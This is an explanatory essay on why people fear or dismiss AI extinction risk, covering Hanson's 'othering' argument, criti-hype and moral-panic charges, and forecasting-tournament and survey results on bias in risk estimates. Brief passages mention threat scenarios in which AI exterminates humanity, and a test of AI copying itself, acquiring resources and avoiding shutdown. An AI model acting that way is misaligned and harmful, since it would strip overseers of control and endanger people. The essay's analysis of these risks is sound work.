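Hanson gives his psychological explanation most fully in a 2023 blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*. Drawing on four decades among futurists, he reports that most people are vaguely optimistic about the future until someone describes a distant one in plausible detail, which makes them deeply uncomfortable. They usually protect themselves by dismissing it as science fiction. ChatGPT made that harder in 2023, he argues, because it let them picture a world in which machines fill many human roles. He compares this with nuclear power fifty years ago, when the public saw a nuclear future unusually vividly and, in effect, voted against it.

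On this account, people's estimates may improve, because a vivid example corrects their assumption that the future will resemble the present. Hanson therefore agrees with Yudkowsky that people ordinarily fail to take the distant future seriously. But he objects to their response, a demand for regulation that he fears could stop progress altogether.

He does think fear distorts judgment in another way, which he calls "othering", or treating a group with suspicion because it is different. He says some people recoil from the idea of a metal mind, and because nobody knows what future AIs will be like, "our fears expand to fill the vacuum". *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk* quotes an earlier passage in which he compares worries about AI to worries about immigrants or rebellious young people. He has also written that people who are frightened enough care little how low the chances are,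 which Sunstein calls probability neglect.

Hanson argues that the fear is selective by asking people to imagine a future without AI. Human cultures have changed enormously, at a pace that roughly follows technology and the economy. He expects economic change to speed up more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If it does, people alive today may share the world with more powerful descendants whose values they find alien. Hanson asks why anyone should fear machine descendants so much more than human ones, and says the people he has asked can offer little explanation.

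In reply, Carlsmith reconstructs the charge of othering as a claim that AIs are no more likely than future humans to kill people, seize power or create a worthless future. If AIs are more likely to do these things, it is reasonable to fear them more. Keeping a murderer away from children is not prejudice, even though he is different from most people. So the accusation of bias holds only if Hanson is right about what AIs will be like. Carlsmith also thinks the comparison could support the opposite conclusion, that we should worry about future humans too if their values will drift so far that they create a world we would find horrifying even after careful reflection.

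If Hanson is right that fear of AI is mostly fear of change, people who fear AI should dislike other new technologies too. A commenter on Hanson's post objected that he and his friends, like Yudkowsky, generally welcome new technologies, but not AI. Carlsmith adds that such people usually care about the welfare of digital minds and don't mind that these run on silicon. So the prediction seems to fail for the people who developed the argument that AI could kill everyone. It may hold better for the wider public, which has often been wary of genetic engineering and nuclear power too.

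### Other explanations of fear

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, partly attributed general gloom about the world to negativity bias, the tendency for bad things to affect people more strongly than good ones. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* applies a related finding by the psychologist Tali Sharot, that people tend to be optimistic about their own lives and pessimistic about their country. This might help explain why more than half of Americans told Pew in 2023 that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, but it is much less useful for explaining why two experts who have read the same papers disagree.

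More recently, Pinker has attacked the scenarios themselves. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, calls most of them preposterous, including one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, ridicules *AI 2027*, a 2025 forecast that the blogger Scott Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI exterminates humanity with biological weapons and drones. A story with so many details is improbable as a whole. But Pinker also remarks that 2027, the authors' most likely year, was only six weeks away. The passage he quotes sets the killing in mid-2030, so the arrival of 2027 won't test that part of the forecast.

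Other critics attribute the fear to social causes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it a moral panic in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*, and said that sincere believers were providing cover for opportunists who would profit from regulation. Michael Lind (2026) uses much the same label in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*. *How A Techno-Optimist Became A Grave Skeptic* (2026) cites earlier panics, such as the beliefs that railways would cause mental breakdowns and that bicycles would make women infertile, but it lists only fears that proved false. The book discussed in The Guardian's *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (2025) lists dangers that people played down, including leaded petrol and Chernobyl. The reviewer responds with more failed prophecies, among them Yudkowsky's own claim that nanotechnology would destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that a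 "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

In *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and entrepreneur, attributes inflated fears of AI mainly to commercial interest. He says that companies training large models have pushed governments to put heavy regulatory burdens on competitors, and that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers of their technology to attract investors. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel had already coined "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but presents them as threats. Scholars of AI ethics have used the idea against warnings of extinction, which they think advertise the technology and distract from its current harms. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus likewise complains that "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" have made AI's real harms worse.

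Scholars of religion have noticed that predictions about AI resemble older beliefs about the end of the world. Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) compared them with Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a corrupt world gives way to a perfect one. He was writing mainly about enthusiasts who hoped to escape death by moving their minds into machines, so any doubt the resemblance casts on predictions of doom also applies to predictions of paradise.

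### Explanations of dismissal

People who take the danger seriously offer psychological explanations for why others don't. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, accuses many AI researchers of denial. He observes that they spent decades defending their work against philosophers who said human-level AI was impossible, yet some began to say the same thing themselves once people asked whether it would be safe. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, similarly wrote in a 2023 blog post that he had known about the arguments for years without taking them to heart, partly because it is painful to think that one's life's work might do great harm.

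Other writers attribute some people's views of AI to resentment or professional habit. The Argument, an online magazine, says academics dismissed AI first, followed by "embittered" artists and internet users. Ferguson (2026), in *Those Who Most Need to Understand AI Don’t Get It*, accuses mainstream economists of tunnel vision, but also says young technologists are too optimistic about AI's benefits.

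Bengio's testimony carries more weight than most accounts of this kind because he was describing his own mind and had little to gain from it. But people who change their views often look for a flaw in their earlier thinking, and someone who came to regard AI fears as silly might just as sincerely report having been caught up in a panic.

### What can be checked

The sceptics' predictions about AI's abilities are easier to test than their motives. Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) reviews Pinker's forecasts. In 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome simple failures, such as not knowing how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. GPT-4 could do that sum, and an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the mathematics of fluids. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026)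 says that dismissing language models was more common than not after ChatGPT's launch in 2022.

This progress badly weakens the charge of criti-hype wherever the charge rests on the assumption that the abilities are mostly advertising. It also fits Russell's account of denial, although honest error would produce the same record. It doesn't establish that capable AI will cause a catastrophe. Alexander quotes Pinker as arguing that any intelligent system solves some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. That could be true of either an extremely dangerous system or a quite safe one.

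If commercial interest explained the warnings, people should stop giving them when they leave the industry. But Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, went on television after leaving to say that humanity might not exist in five years. Former employees may have other motives, such as wanting attention. Companies have at least as much reason to reassure the public as to alarm it, since they need customers and want to avoid restrictions. Their interests could therefore lead them to exaggerate the danger or to hide it. Ng and Andreessen invest in AI companies, which gives them an interest in light regulation.

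An economist Shapira interviewed said he had raised his estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI in response to an argument, which we wouldn't expect if fear were a matter of fixed temperament. He had put the risk at 0.1% a couple of months earlier, but had since come to think, perhaps wrongly, that the stage after chatbots, which he called a "genie", would be more dangerous than the godlike AI that might follow it.

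A proven motive can still affect how much someone's word is worth. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is very dangerous, and then hears an expert's warning. If the expert would warn with 80% probability when the danger is real and 20% when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%.

Now suppose the expert profits from the warning and would have given it 80% of the time whether or not the danger was real. Both likelihoods are then 80%, so the probability of the danger returns to 10%. Exposing her motive removes the effect of her testimony, but it doesn't make the danger less likely than it seemed before she spoke. It also doesn't weaken any argument that other people can examine for themselves. Similarly, an expert who would reassure people whatever the truth provides no evidence of safety.

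Disputes about motive can easily crowd out the arguments, which is consistent with Yudkowsky's final caution. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or promoting others who said, that Alexander and others fear AI only because they are male, and that their unconventional lifestyles make them untrustworthy. Pinker replied that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person, and that he had mainly contributed arguments about AI itself. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, quotes Pinker's description of numerical odds of extinction as "moods with decimal points". She also notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it, and that their real disagreement is about what kind of thing AI is.

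Marcus handled Coxon's case better. He rejected the five-year prediction but defended Coxon against people who were spreading falsehoods about his career and calling him a political operative. Marcus wrote that Coxon was in a position to report what people inside the companies believed, but that other claims he made were speculative or outside his expertise.

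## What forecasts and surveys show about bias in AI risk estimates

Some researchers have looked for errors in risk estimates by collecting forecasts from many people, checking those whose outcomes are now known, and varying the wording of questions. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody can yet check a forecast of extinction by 2100.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament for 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts on questions such as who will win a foreign election. The experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

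In Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director describes the procedure. Participants first gave their forecasts privately, then worked in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, where they could revise their answers. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to debate each other. Finally, each team read what the others had concluded. Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in time to pay participants in 2022 for accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the organisers instead offered bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

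The median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 were:

| Cause | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% |
| Asteroids and other non-human causes | 0.004% | about the same |
| Any cause | 6% | 1% |

The agreement about asteroids suggests that the experts don't exaggerate every small probability. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups had the same record. The groups disagreed about dangers that have no such record, which fits Kahneman's doubts about long-term prediction. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Their general sense of how fragile the world is may therefore influence their views on AI, though the correlation doesn't show whose sense is right.

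Four months of argument changed few minds. The AI experts' median estimate did fall from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, but the experts' figure was still about eight times as high. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the experts might have lowered their estimates because they were persuaded, or because news during the tournament reassured them that people were paying more attention to AI safety.

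### Evidence of inflated fear

The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants who strongly believed in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suspect that some of these participants were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, which they suggest people do more freely when events won't soon prove them wrong.

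The pattern can also be explained without bias. A perfect reasoner who expected dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

The same worried participants also overestimated how much AI risk others would predict. This was clearly a mistake, because the organisers could compare the guesses with the actual forecasts. It suggests that worried people thought their views were more widely shared than they were. But people can misjudge others' opinions and still be right about AI.

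The Forecasting Research Institute also found that participants who best predicted the forecasts of others gave lower estimates of every risk. This may partly be an artefact of the sample, because more than half the participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were mostly low. A participant with a low estimate could therefore predict the others' forecasts well just by assuming that they agreed with her.

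The choice of experts probably raised their median estimate. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. Social pressure at meetups might make people more afraid, but people might also go because they have studied the arguments and found them convincing. The attendance figures are consistent with both explanations. Either way, the 3% estimate, which comes from only 29 AI specialists, shouldn't be read as the opinion of AI experts in general.

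Experts also dropped out far more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%). One reader of the results suggested that the experts who took part were unusually open to strange ideas, and so to arguments that AI could end the world. Nobody tested this, though the organisers could have used a personality questionnaire to do so.

### Evidence of complacency about progress

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the answers with what happened, and both groups had badly underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved:

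| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On each of the four tests, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results probably reflect a single surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, so the experts' advantage is closer to the ratio for one test than to the product of all four. That product, about 65 to 1, would apply only if the results were independent.

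AI researchers also seem to have expected slower progress than they got. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 of them in the autumn of 2023. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. A similar survey in 2022, before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, had put that date at 2060.

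Forecasters erred in the opposite direction on climate technology. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air. The median forecast was 0.32 million tonnes among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on carbon capture. Enthusiasm for their own subjects could explain both results.

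Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than rules that assumed no change or a continuation of current trends. Expecting little change therefore works well on most subjects, but it may be why superforecasters did so poorly on AI.

Experts and superforecasters have since raised their expectations of AI's impact. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, while the public's rating hardly changed.

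The panel may still be underestimating how fast AI will improve. It forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May the testing group METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The record had risen in 18 days by about five-sixths of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year.

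The measurement is rough, though. METR (2026) warned in January that its margins of error were very wide. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest.

### Why faster progress doesn't settle the risk

A person can underestimate AI's progress without underestimating its danger. If we leave aside harm from weaker systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is

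P(powerful AI by 2100) × P(catastrophe by 2100, if there is powerful AI).

A forecaster surprised by a benchmark result should raise the first number. The result may tell her little about the second.

When the organisers asked the superforecasters to suppose that AI of roughly human ability or transformative power would arrive by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 more than quadrupled, but only to about 1%. Correcting their timetable would therefore still have left their estimate well below the AI experts'.

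The institute later brought together 22 people with even more sharply opposed views, and Karger described the results to Rodriguez and Harris. The worried group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. But the worried group gave an 88% chance, and the sceptics 90%, that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. Almost all of their disagreement was therefore about what would happen once such systems existed. Dividing each group's risk by its chance of such AI puts the risk if it is developed at about 28% for the worried group and 0.11% for the sceptics.

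Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the project, and Karger thought they came to understand one another's arguments, but their estimates barely moved closer together. The institute also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow the gap between the groups. By the participants' own predictions, even the best of these would narrow it by only about one percentage point. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if independent testers found that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They put the chance of such a finding by 2030 at about 1%.

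The groups disagreed much less about the distant future. The worried group put the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly terrible collapse within the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The sceptics were counting more on a long delay than on AI being safe, so signs that dangerous abilities are arriving early would be a good reason for them to worry more.

The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the settled questions and their estimates of long-term risks. The test was weak because it used only 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, and the groups differed little in accuracy. Still, the result doesn't support claims that good forecasters have shown AI risk to be small or large.

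### How wording changes the numbers

Grace and colleagues asked some researchers for the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and the median answer was 5%. They asked others for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%.

Failing to control AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from that failure can't be more probable than extinction from AI advances in general. The answers resemble the conjunction fallacy, particularly as it appeared in the experiment about a diplomatic break and an invasion, where separate groups also judged the two versions.

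No researcher saw both versions, so the result doesn't prove that any individual was inconsistent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because a 2022 survey produced the same two medians. But the averages were closer together, at 16.2% and 19.4%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. Some researchers may also have misread the second version as asking how likely extinction would be *if* humans lost control.

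Even if the wording did mislead people, it isn't clear which answer is less accurate. Mentioning loss of control may have led researchers to overestimate the chance of a vivid scenario. It may equally have reminded them of a danger they had overlooked when answering the broader question, in which case the 5% was too low.

The survey's forecasts of progress depended even more on wording. The forecast date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every *task*, but 2116 for machines being able to take over every *occupation*, although the two achievements sound nearly the same.

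The largest effect came from members of the public. Alongside the tournament, the institute asked 912 college graduates to estimate extinction risks as percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The researchers then surveyed the same group again, this time giving ten examples of known probabilities, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of being killed by lightning, and asking for answers in the form "1 in X". The median for any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

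The second survey changed the format and supplied the examples at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. People may associate percentages with everyday uncertainties and long odds with lotteries. They may also have copied the examples. In a version without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Perhaps they only meant that extinction was very unlikely and had no particular figure in mind.

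Karger gave Rodriguez and Harris a similar example. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she told an interviewer that she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%, a risk of death that most people would not call optimistic.

These results cast doubt on any survey that asks the public for a percentage, including the one in which Coleman and colleagues found a median of 5% among Americans. They don't show that the tiny odds are right. Researchers could test which format works better by asking people about risks whose frequency is known. In the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. The example made her estimate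 more accurate by raising it, but this was one person answering one question.

Researchers haven't repeated the experiment with superforecasters or AI experts. Both groups are more used to probabilities, and many of the experts already had settled opinions. So the effect would probably be smaller, though it could be hundreds of times smaller and still matter. Grace and colleagues point out that AI researchers who had thought more about the risks gave higher estimates, and they doubt that more examples would lower those estimates radically.

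### Who chooses to answer

Only 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted took the survey, which is normal for a large survey of experts. The published estimates are too high as a summary of the field if worried researchers were more willing to answer, and too low if those who dismissed the subject were.

A much stronger selection effect appears in a survey of people who chose to attend a talk arguing that AI might kill everyone. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at Harvard in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a short talk based on the book, and Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to him. Of about 180 people present, 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

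The median answer before the talk was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023. Much of the gap is probably because the audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which makes disaster more likely. And only one of the seven answer ranges was below 5%, which may have suggested that higher answers were normal.

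Several surveys included an identically worded question about whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In the Harvard audience, 93% agreed before the talk. In a 2023 poll of American voters, 70% agreed, and among Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did. AI improved a great deal between these surveys, so selection may not explain the whole difference, but the audience was a poor guide to opinion at Harvard.

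The talk raised the median estimate to the 60–80% range. Among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the arguments, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and the other eight didn't change theirs. Newcomers may have learned something that the experts already knew, or they may have been easier to sway because they hadn't yet heard the best counterarguments.
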